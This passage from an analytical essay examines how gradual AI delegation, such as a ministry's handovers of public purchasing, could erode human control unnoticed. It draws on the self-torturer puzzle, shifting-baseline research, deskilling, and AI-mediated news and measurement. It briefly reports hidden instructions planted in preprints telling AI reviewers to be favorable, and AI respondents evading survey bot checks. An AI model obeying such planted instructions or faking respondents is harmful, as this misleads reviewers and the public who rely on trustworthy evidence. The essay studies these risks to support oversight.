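Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer need not have made a mistake at any particular setting. They compare him to someone writing a book who is tempted to read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon. One more article would not stop her from finishing the book, and the same is true of every other article on every other afternoon. But if she always reads one more, she will never finish. A pattern of actions can therefore be irrational even though none of the actions in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality."

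Writing a book is what Tenenbaum and Raffman call a vague project, because nothing settles exactly how much work it needs or when. On their account, a person with such a project must do enough over the whole period, and she may work on it at a given moment even when she would prefer to do something else. The self-torturer has a vague project of living without much pain, so he must stop at some point, and he may refuse $10,000 for a turn he would accept if it were the only one offered.

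Keeping public purchasing under human control looks like a vague project too. The ministry has to keep enough of the decisions, but no particular one. An official therefore doesn't need to find anything wrong with the 90th handover to refuse it. This helps people who object to a single step, because they are usually asked what is wrong with that step, and often they can't truthfully name anything.

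Elson thinks the standard theory can handle the self-torturer's puzzle without any of this. He treats it as a sorites about whether the money for the next turn is worth the added pain. The early turns are clearly worth it, the late ones clearly aren't, and the ones in between are unclear. The man should stop somewhere in that middle zone, and no point within it is clearly better than the others.

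This answer works less well for another case that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The thousandth is then no riskier than the first, so there is no turning point, not even a blurred one. On the standard theory, a smoker whose preferences stay the same should smoke every cigarette or none, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can be rational to smoke a few and quit. Delegation could be like this. If each of the 200 handovers had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the last would look as safe as the first, but the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

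White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer and a rival view incomplete. The rival view is that the man should pick a stopping point in advance and stick to it. Michael Bratman defends this kind of plan, arguing that someone who abandons it once has little reason to expect that he will stop later. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person could plan to stop at setting 25, stop at 26 instead, and have nothing to regret. They say people do this all the time, such as when someone takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web and gets back to it in time.

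That seems right about one person with a memo to finish, who has a deadline and remembers the whole afternoon. But a ministry changes its ministers every few years and has no date by which it must stop delegating. Anyone who wants to waive a limit can also point out that the last waiver did no harm. Bratman's worry is therefore more convincing for institutions than for individuals, which is an argument for setting thresholds in advance.

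### Asking about the whole sequence

Suppose the auditor reviews each handover and asks only whether it was a bad step. She will say no almost every time, and she will almost always be right. She could protect herself against a moving baseline by comparing the present with year 0. In this case, that comparison would show her the total loss but give her no grounds for objecting to the proposal she is reviewing.

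Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a second self-torturer who has amnesia. He forgets each turn of the dial, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems perfectly reasonable each time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony. The original self-torturer, who remembers, does not seem reasonable, and the only difference is that he knows each offer is one of a series. An auditor who sees each proposal without the file on the earlier ones is in the amnesiac's position, as is a ministry where a different department approves each handover.

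The auditor would do better to ask whether the ministry would have accepted its present position, or the one that the next ten handovers will lead to, if somebody had offered it all at once. The self-torturer would never choose the last setting if asked to pick one for life. Asking this can raise an alarm even when every step passes inspection. It can also raise false alarms, because almost any useful delegation could be the start of a series that ends badly. In Elson's example, a man who refused the first turn for fear of the thousandth would lose the benefit of ten good ones. The auditor has to compare whole positions, so she needs a record of the first one.

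Distant positions are also much easier to tell apart statistically than neighboring ones. In a reply to Quinn that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the self-torturer try the settings many times and record how he describes each one. Some neighboring settings must differ in how often he gives a particular description, since the first and last obviously do. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, he would need roughly 64,000 trials of each setting. About 30 trials of each would give him the same chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 30%.

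### Waiting for one great occasion

People who suspect that the whole sequence is bad may still wait for a better moment to object. In *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), a book about ordinary Germans under the Nazis, the American journalist Milton Mayer reports a conversation with an academic colleague, a philologist who had opposed Nazism in principle but done nothing. The philologist recalled that each measure was only a little worse than the one before. He kept waiting for "one great shocking occasion" when others would join him in resisting, but it never came. He asked why he should make a stand at step C, which was not much worse than step B, if he had not made one at B. Colleagues called people with his worries alarmists, and he could not prove them wrong without knowing how things would end.

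His account adds two difficulties to Quinn's puzzle. First, the self-torturer decides alone, but a protest usually needs many people to act at the same time. They can time it around a shocking event, but a series of gradual steps never includes one. Thousands of officials could each conclude that their ministry had gone too far without any of them having a reason to speak up on one day rather than another. Second, accepting one step becomes an argument for accepting the next, because someone who objects at step C has to explain why she signed step B.

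The colleague's account is weak evidence about how people in general respond to gradual change. It comes from one man looking back after the war, and he had reason to describe events in a way that made his inaction understandable, though he blamed himself severely. Mayer's main subjects, who did not include the colleague, were only ten men from one small town in Hesse.

The regime also frightened people into silence. The colleague mentions intimidation by the law and the Party, and says that once the war began, any criticism risked the most severe punishment. Some of what he remembers as waiting may have been fear. Some of the early steps were also large. Within two months of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, the government had suspended civil liberties and gained the power to make laws without parliament. Communists and Jews noticed what was happening to them, and the steps looked small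 mainly to people who were not yet targets.

The ministry's officials would probably have less to fear from objecting than the philologist did. But he thought each measure was worse than the last, and he was uneasy for years. The officials might never feel uneasy if every handover saves money and speeds up the work.

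## How each generation resets the standard

The ministry's officials knew how public purchasing worked before the AI system arrived, but their successors won't. A woman who joins after the 150th handover may never have seen a colleague judge a bid, and she will reasonably assume that the office has always worked much as it did in her first year. As staff are replaced, knowledge of how the ministry used to work can disappear even if no official forgets anything.

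### Fish stocks at the start of a career

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and judges later changes against them. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. Scientists end up accepting the slow disappearance of species and setting recovery targets too low. Pauly wanted them to take old anecdotes more seriously, and he repeated one about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because there was no market for them.

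The Songhua River at Harbin, in northeastern China, shows how much depends on the starting year. It had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000, according to *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025). Cleaner water and restocking brought the number back to 64 by 2020. A biologist who started work in 2000 has seen the number nearly double, while one who started in the 1970s has seen a loss of 15 species. Both remember correctly, but they would probably disagree about whether the river still needs help.

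### What would count as evidence

Pauly did not test his argument. Sarah Papworth and colleagues tried to test it in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what things were like before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people lose or revise their own memories of how things were and come to believe that things were always as they are now.

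They also set two conditions for evidence of either. The environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions of the change must differ by age or experience in a way that fits independent data. To show generational amnesia, researchers also need older and younger people to agree about present conditions, since otherwise the young might just know less about the subject.

These conditions are stricter than they look. If old fishers report a decline and young ones don't, the old ones may be right, or they may be remembering a few exceptional catches. Gao and colleagues call the latter a memory illusion. They also list change blindness, in which people don't notice a change as it happens and so can't later forget it. Only data from the earlier period can distinguish these explanations, and for most places and questions nobody collected any.

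Papworth's team had such data for Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), they asked 50 residents which three birds were most common in the village in 2006 and which three had been most common twenty years earlier. Over that period, the blackbird had replaced the feral pigeon in the top three. Older and younger residents were equally good at naming the current birds, but older residents were better at naming the earlier ones. They were also better at judging whether house sparrows, starlings and wood pigeons had become more or less common, though not blue tits.

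Villagers who thought nothing had changed also showed signs of personal amnesia, as they tended to name today's common birds when asked about the past. The sample was small, at fifty people in one village, but the design was good because everyone answered about the same two dates. Younger residents therefore had to describe a time they had barely known or not known at all.

### Counting votes

Soga and Gaston's *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, most of them about climate or fish. The studies contained 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment, 13 of which had unclear or mixed results. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the remaining 64 (86%), and younger people did in the other nine.

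The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average their results, so they used vote counting. Each measure gets one vote for the direction of its result, regardless of the difference's size or statistical significance. If age made no difference, about 32 of the 64 votes should go each way, and a split of 55 to nine would be extremely unlikely. But a tiny difference in a survey of 20 farmers counts as much as a huge one in a survey of 2,000, so the method can show that a direction is common but not that the effect is large. The effects ranged from almost nothing to large differences. Among Italian fishers, for example, the youngest generation thought that over 80% fewer bottom-dwelling species had become depleted than the oldest did.

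The studies were of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5. Only half accounted for even one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the difference between ages. All surveyed people at a single point in time, so they can't show anyone's baseline moving. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no effect never published, which may partly explain why 22 of the 23 clear results on depleted resources, mostly fish, were in the same direction.

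Older people may also misremember, and most of the studies had no historical data to check their memories against. Soga and Gaston think this matters little because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. That seems right about the direction of change but not its size, since someone can correctly remember that there used to be more fish and still exaggerate how many.

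Another problem is that many of the studies asked people how much change they had perceived. A fisher of 70 has lived through more change than a fisher of 25, so he should report more even if both have perfect memories and the younger man has read every historical record. So 86% is a poor estimate of how common generational amnesia is. It is mainly evidence that old and young people have different pictures of the past, which is a precondition for generational amnesia.

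### A larger test with British birds

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used better data. The researchers showed 330 people in southeast England a list of ten bird species and asked them to rank the ones they recognized from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they were 18. They then compared the answers with bird counts going back to 1966.

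Age made no difference to accuracy about the present, but older people were more accurate about the past, even though they had to think back further. The correlation between the remembered ranking and the recorded one rose by 0.007 with each year of age, or 0.28 for a forty-year difference in age, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

This is good evidence of a difference between generations, but not quite the one Pauly described. Each participant was recalling their own youth. A 25-year-old who got the ranking wrong was wrong about something she had lived through only seven years earlier, and the survey did not cover what she knew about earlier decades. Perhaps people who grew up more recently paid less attention to birds at 18.

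*The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Jones, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, also reports that older people were no more accurate than younger ones at saying whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same, which fits the theory poorly. People who could recognize more species did better, whatever their age. Personal amnesia was rare, with only four clear cases among about 200 people who had lived in the region at both times. People can stop remarking on something and still remember it when a researcher asks, so this finding need not conflict with the quick adjustment that Moore and colleagues found in posts about the weather.

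Older participants also gave some declining birds a higher priority for conservation. The odds of giving the house sparrow a higher priority rose by 3.6% with each year of age, so a 65-year-old's odds were about four times those of a 25-year-old. The same was true of the tree pipit but not the cuckoo, which had declined even more than the sparrow. Older participants also gave a higher priority to the blue tit and the goldfinch, which had become more common, so older people may simply want more protection for the birds in their gardens.

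### People who manage birds

The evidence is weaker for professionals, the group Pauly's claim was about. Jones and her colleagues interviewed 44 paid workers and volunteers who managed or monitored birds on English nature reserves. The main analysis used 18 pairs, each from a single reserve. On average, the more experienced member of each pair had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced member seven years earlier. The researchers asked about six species, including the nightingale, which had declined by 93% in England since 1967. For each species, they asked how many birds were on the reserve, how many it could support if staff managed it entirely for that species, and how many the staff should aim for.

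Experience had no significant effect on any of these numbers for any species. If the newer staff had taken the depleted populations as normal, they should have given lower maximums and targets for the birds in decline.

With only 18 pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Jones calculated that detecting differences of the size she observed would usually take well over 100 pairs, and thousands for some questions. She concludes that any effect would be too small to matter in practice, which is plausible but hard to establish from so few people. The question about the maximum was also hypothetical, so answers might reflect knowledge of habitats more than memory of the past.

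Access to monitoring data could explain the result. British volunteers have counted birds for decades, and a warden who started last year can look up the nightingale's decline in a few minutes. Jones mentions access to datasets and written records as a possible cause, along with communication between colleagues and a strong connection to nature, but she didn't test any of them. The pairs worked on the same reserves, so they may just have talked to each other.

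Jones discusses two earlier studies, and only the first fits the idea that data protected the bird managers. Among 54 coral reef experts in Florida, neither age nor experience affected perceived baselines, and only 17% relied on their own impressions over other sources when making decisions. In the second study, about 60% of managers of protected areas judged the state of the vegetation accurately and experience again made no difference, yet most of them relied only on what they had seen for themselves. The idea is therefore a fairly uncertain inference. One of the bird managers complained to Jones that "things that we think we will remember are never recorded."

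Even written records may reflect what the writer's generation considered normal. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the severity of wet and dry years recorded in northern Chinese archives from 1470 to 1900 with tree rings. The two agreed somewhat better when the researchers judged each year's tree rings against the surrounding 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. Apparently, the people who wrote "severe drought" meant severe by the standards of their own lifetimes. The improvement was small, at most about 5% over the full period and about 20% within stretches of two centuries, and tree rings are only a rough guide to rainfall. But the finding makes sense, because a description, unlike a count of nightingales, depends on what the writer is used to. In a town's minutes, "a full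 debate" may mean three evenings in one decade and twenty minutes in another.

### Rome after Augustus

The Roman historian Tacitus thought something similar had happened to political control. Augustus won sole power at the battle of Actium in 31 BC and ruled until his death in AD 14. Rome kept the Republic's consuls and senate, but Augustus had the army and the final say. In the *Annals* (1.3), Tacitus writes that by the end of the reign the offices still had the same names, the younger men had been born after Actium, and most of the old men had been born during the civil wars. He asks how many people were left who had seen the Republic.

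The arithmetic supports him. A man who was 20 at Actium was about 64 when Augustus died. A man who was 20 when the civil wars began in 49 BC, and so could remember the Republic working at all normally, would have been over 80.

Tacitus gives other reasons for the lack of resistance, and they may have mattered more. The boldest opponents had died in battle or in the purges. Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts and the people with cheap grain, and nobles who cooperated got money and office. The provinces didn't miss the Republic because its governors had robbed them. Most of these people could accept the new arrangement while still remembering the old one. Tacitus was also a senator who resented what his class had lost, and he was writing about a century later, so his remark is a shrewd but partisan observation rather than a measurement.

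He is a problem for the strongest version of the idea, since he noticed the loss although he was born about eighty-five years after Actium. He and other senators had read about the Republic. When conspirators killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the senate met to discuss restoring the old liberty. In the historian Josephus's account, the consul Sentius Saturninus told the senate that he was too young to remember it. The soldiers had already picked Claudius as the next emperor, and the debate came to nothing. These senators had noticed the loss and minded it, but they could no longer do anything about it.

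### How fast the witnesses leave

A profession can lose its witnesses faster than Rome did. Suppose 5% of its members leave every year and newcomers replace them. The share who remember working before AI is then 0.95ᵗ after t years, and it reaches one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

After 30 years, about 21% would be left. If turnover were 10% a year, half would be gone in under seven years, and at 2% a year that would take about 34 years.

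This assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If the longest-serving always left first, half of the original staff would be gone in ten years and all of them in twenty. The share who remember the old way also falls faster when a profession grows, because new recruits dilute the old staff. But if a profession stops hiring, as the town did with its clerks, everyone still working there remembers the old way until the last of them retires.

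The model of the town's moving baseline also covers turnover. Even if every employee keeps her first-year baseline for life, the average baseline among the staff moves, because 5% of them are new each year and take the current level of control as their baseline. The same equation applies, with an α of 0.05 instead of 0.4. When control falls by 2 points a year, the average gap that people feel now approaches 2/0.05 = 40 points. It passes the threshold of 8 in year 5, only a year later than it would for someone who remembered year 0 perfectly. Turnover by itself is therefore bad at hiding a loss that is still going on, because anyone with four years' service has seen control fall by 8 points.

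Turnover hides a loss much better once the loss has stopped growing. Suppose the decline stops after 20 years, with the index at 60. The average gap is then about 26 points, but it shrinks by 5% a year as people leave, and after another 23 years it is below 8. Most of the staff would have no reason to think 60 was low. This is closer to what Tacitus described, since Augustus made his main constitutional changes early and kept them in place for decades.

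How much generational amnesia matters depends on how quickly AI spreads. If Christiano was right that the gradual phase might last about a year, a profession with 5% annual turnover would lose only one in twenty of the people who remember how it worked before. Generational amnesia could not then explain why nobody objected during that year, though it might explain why nobody asks for the control back thirty years later.

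### People who learn their work with AI

Newcomers may not only have no memory of the old way of working but also never acquire the skills it required. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper on medicine, calls this "never-skilling," as distinct from deskilling, the loss of a skill somebody already had. It also describes "mis-skilling," in which people absorb an AI system's errors into their own judgment. A doctor who has never read a scan without the software will find it harder to judge how well she could do alone than one who has read scans unaided for twenty years.

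This could also make her a weaker check on the system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for the specialists who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognize when the AI is wrong. The review acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their field, and that the concern comes from other kinds of imaging and from general theory. Inexperienced readers also tend to gain the most from AI support, so the trainees with the most to lose in the long run may at first appear to improve the most.

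The best evidence about learners comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. They did not think they had learned less. A fairly simple design change prevented most of the harm in another group, whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of simply answering. The experiment covered a few lessons, not a career, but it suggests that learners may not notice when relying on AI causes them to learn less.

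Little long-term evidence exists yet on professionals who trained with AI from the start, because few of them have finished training. There is some evidence on people who learned their work before AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an editorial from October 2026, cites a review in which doctors' performance dropped when researchers took the AI support away. If such drops are common, the figure of 13.5 years is too optimistic. A surgeon who remembers operating without AI can still describe how things were, but she may no longer be able to operate that way.

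Doctors are aware of this risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found widespread concern about losing procedural skills, even though most respondents worked in places where AI was still rare. The survey measured opinions, not skills, so it can't show that anyone's skills have declined. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study on cancer care, clinicians proposed requiring doctors to do a set amount of work without AI and having younger doctors redo some of the AI's work by hand.

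However, these people have the old baseline. They know what a trainee should be able to do because they once had to do it. Whether the proposed rules survive may depend on whether future hospital leaders who never worked that way see any point in them.

Some skills are also not worth keeping. Patients lose nothing if their doctor never learns to fill in billing forms. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will augment doctors, partly by taking over repetitive work such as documentation and billing, though it too acknowledges the danger for those early in their careers. *The Generational Long View of AI* makes the pessimistic case. It describes a "silent cognitive erosion," in which the abilities that oversight requires slowly weaken while results still look good. The paper is a conceptual framework and offers no data on whether this erosion is happening.

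### Generations that raised the standard

A generation can reject conditions it grew up with. The British members of parliament who voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire had grown up with it, as had their parents and grandparents. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and people who began their working lives in smoke-filled offices later voted to ban smoking there. They relied on moral arguments in the first case and medical evidence in the second, rather than on memories of a past they wanted to restore.

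Almost none of the women who demanded the vote at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 had ever had it. People can want a say in how they are governed without remembering having had one, and this is a serious objection to the idea that generational amnesia would make a loss of control to AI permanent. Young people might find it absurd that a town can't write its own budget, just as their grandparents found it absurd that women couldn't vote.

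But the women at Seneca Falls could see men voting. Enslaved people, who had never needed anyone to raise their standards, could see free people, and doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers. People in each of these movements could compare their situation with something in the present, so they didn't need to remember a different past. Residents of a town that had lost control of its budget could do the same only if some other town still wrote its own. The movements could also point to suffering or exclusion, whereas the residents might have excellent services and nothing obvious to complain about.

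Smoking also became rarer, whereas decisions by AI systems are becoming more common. People kept growing less tolerant of smoking as it declined, much as the experiments of Levari and colleagues would suggest.

A generation also has trouble telling whether it has raised its standards or lowered them. People today regard the past acceptance of smoking in hospitals as ignorance. A future council might regard the years when tired amateurs argued over the town's money until midnight in the same way. That judgment would be right if the AI system's budgets were better and the town could still replace the system when it wanted to. But the councillors would probably feel just as superior if the town could no longer replace it.

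## Where AI systems already stand between people and the evidence

People who never knew the old way of working need trustworthy reports to learn about it, and people who remember it need them to find out whether the same change has happened elsewhere. AI systems now help produce many of these reports, including reports about how much influence AI has.

Suppose a resident of the town wants to know how many other councils still write their own budgets. She can't visit them all, so somebody has to survey them, sort their answers, work out the trend and publish an article about it. She then has to find the article, and may read only a summary. If an AI system gathers, selects, classifies, summarizes or writes the information at any of these stages, she gets an AI-mediated report.

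### Asking and sorting

The first risk is that survey answers don't come from people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that took on an invented person's age, education and views, and kept its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have flipped the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

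Such a small number would have been enough because the polls were close. Westwood showed that corrupting a survey is cheap and hard to detect, but he did not measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI systems.

Someone then has to sort the answers, and statistical agencies gave much of this work to software years ago. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects hundreds of thousands of short written accounts of workplace injuries, and its staff used to read each one and assign codes for the worker's occupation, the injury and its cause. Software began assigning some of the codes in 2014 and eventually assigned more than 85% of them, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. In the bureau's tests, the software was more accurate on average than trained human coders.

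Software of this kind can be more accurate on average and still make systematic mistakes about something new, because it learns from codes that people assigned in the past. If a finance officer now spends her days approving an AI system's drafts, the software may still code her as a finance officer, and the statistics would show no change in who does the town's finances. A human coder using the same list of occupations might choose the same code, but could also tell a supervisor that the list was out of date.

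### Analyzing and publishing

Researchers increasingly use AI to write up their findings. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) estimates that researchers used AI on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Kobak and colleagues used the vocabulary of earlier abstracts to predict how often each word should appear that year, then looked for words that were far more common than predicted, such as "delves." Because its baseline is fixed, this method is less likely to mislead than a reader's impression, but it will work less well as writers learn to delete the words it detects. It also can't distinguish a researcher who asked AI to correct her English from one who asked it to interpret her data.

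Other researchers are supposed to catch mistakes before publication, and some have handed this work to AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI writing, examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. It classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, as *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Reviewers in that field probably use AI more than reviewers in most other fields.

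Newspapers rarely tell their readers when AI has written an article. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles that some 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, the true share would still be about 8%. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

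A local paper is also where the resident would most likely read about her council. An AI-written article can be accurate, especially if it only restates published figures. But a reporter at a budget meeting may notice that it lasted only twenty minutes, and an AI system working from the council's press release can't report that unless the release includes it.

### Finding the report and reading the summary

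In 2026, 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette notes that the share using chatbots for news did not rise in Britain or the United States.

According to the University of Oxford, these figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, so Westwood's warning applies to them. If real use had stayed at 7%, AI respondents who always answered yes could have produced the whole rise to 10% by making up about 3.2% of the sample (0.968 × 7% + 3.2% ≈ 10%). Nothing suggests that this happened, but even a small share of AI respondents could distort a survey about a habit that few people have.

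A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. They make up only about 3% of everyone, but they rely on AI to check the news as well as to get it. The Reuters Institute found this use relatively common where there is little press freedom, such as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where people distrust the news, such as in Hungary and Romania. In these places, a chatbot may well be a better judge of reliability than a local newspaper.

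Close to half of the people who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through to the source. Across 27 markets, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through. People who clicked through from chatbots were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news than those who clicked through from search engines or social media. People tend to overstate good habits, so the true share who click through may be lower.

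The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a resident who searches for council budgets will probably read only the summary.

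*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of how accurately AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. An assistant might, for example, name Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. An earlier BBC round found significant problems in 51% of answers, and the BBC's part of the second round showed some improvement.

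Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, which gave the graders some reason to be strict. The answers date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models that produced them, so 45% is a poor estimate of the current error rate. A missing or wrong source may matter more to the resident than a wrong fact, because she needs the source to check the fact.

Some authors now write for the AI systems that will summarize their work. One example is *From AGI to ASI*, a 57-page paper that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. According to *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the paper opens with instructions for AI assistants to give its definitions, keep its lists in full and consider whether its conclusions have stood the test of time. This is a sensible and open way to get a better summary. However, Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive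 review only': Researchers hide AI prompts in papers* (2025) that it had found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favorable.

### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

One estimate of AI's influence passed through AI at several of these stages. Anthropic published the estimate in September 2026, and it put the share of the company's AI research and development led by its model Claude at about 26% as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements that would help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The others cover the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

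IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff and AI systems carried out these tasks. A separate Claude model then graded AI's part in them on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI.

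The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The grader rated none of the work AL5 and over 90% "collaborates" or higher.

A separate grader could catch cases where the first model had misread a record or drawn a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. But two Claude models are likely to share some biases. If both tend to credit AI with work that a researcher had already planned in an unrecorded conversation, the grader will confirm the first model's mistake.

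The 26% is also sensitive to where the grader draws one line. At least 64% of the work was at "collaborates" or above but below "leads." Suppose the grader put a tenth of the collaborative work in the "leads" category by mistake, and a tenth of the AI-led work in the category below. If L is the true share that Claude led, and the two categories together make up 90%, then

0.9L + 0.1(90 − L) = 26, so L ≈ 21.

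The rise since February is harder to attribute to grading error. If the grader often misclassified collaboration as leadership, the February figure should have been above 1% too, provided that collaboration was already common and Anthropic applied the same standard to both months. One source of error could still have grown: if Claude wrote more of the company's records by the summer, those records may describe Claude's part in the work more fully than people's.

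Readers can't treat the result as an independent measurement, however careful the procedure was. Anthropic employed the people, kept the records, built the models that investigated and graded the work, and chose what to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the company's internal messages. Anthropic could also benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high one promotes Claude and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's argument for slowing AI development, while a low one would make the company look more firmly in control of its research.

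Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the independent evaluator METR published an assessment in November based partly on internal data. Press coverage can't provide this kind of outside check. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both report the company's estimate, so someone who read them and the Chinese article would have seen the same measurement three times.

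Outsiders have few alternatives to the companies' own evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He warns that others at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the math but no person besides himself had. So an outsider's analysis of Claude's influence relied on Anthropic for its starting number and on Claude to find mistakes. Readers can check the math themselves, though, unlike the 15,000 tasks.

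### Google's two answers

Google DeepMind's public statements are harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," although AI had automated some of the work. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

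At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of his Financial Times interview, reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited it with the faster pace of releases. But in the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said that nothing had changed overnight. He said the lab had chosen its investments six or seven months earlier, and they had paid off one by one.

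These statements may be compatible. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress, if the remaining problems are getting harder. The lab may also have changed between October and late November, though that is a short time. The audiences differed too. A safety report has to cover whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability, while the interview came a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over its spending on AI. People outside Google can't tell which explanation is right, because Google supplied the evidence for all of them.

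Google's October finding wouldn't contradict Anthropic's estimate either, even if both concerned the same company, because the share of work Claude does doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If that 26% of the work had taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because people have to check what it does.

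### What AI makes it possible to count

Without AI, some of these facts would not be available. An Anthropic study of how people use its programming agent covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. At five minutes a session, one person would need nearly 17 working years to read them, and users might reasonably object to a stranger reading their work. In another analysis, Anthropic sorted a sample of conversations into more than 3,000 kinds of work task and found that the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Economists who wanted to know how people used earlier office technology mostly had to ask them and rely on their memory, which is less precise.

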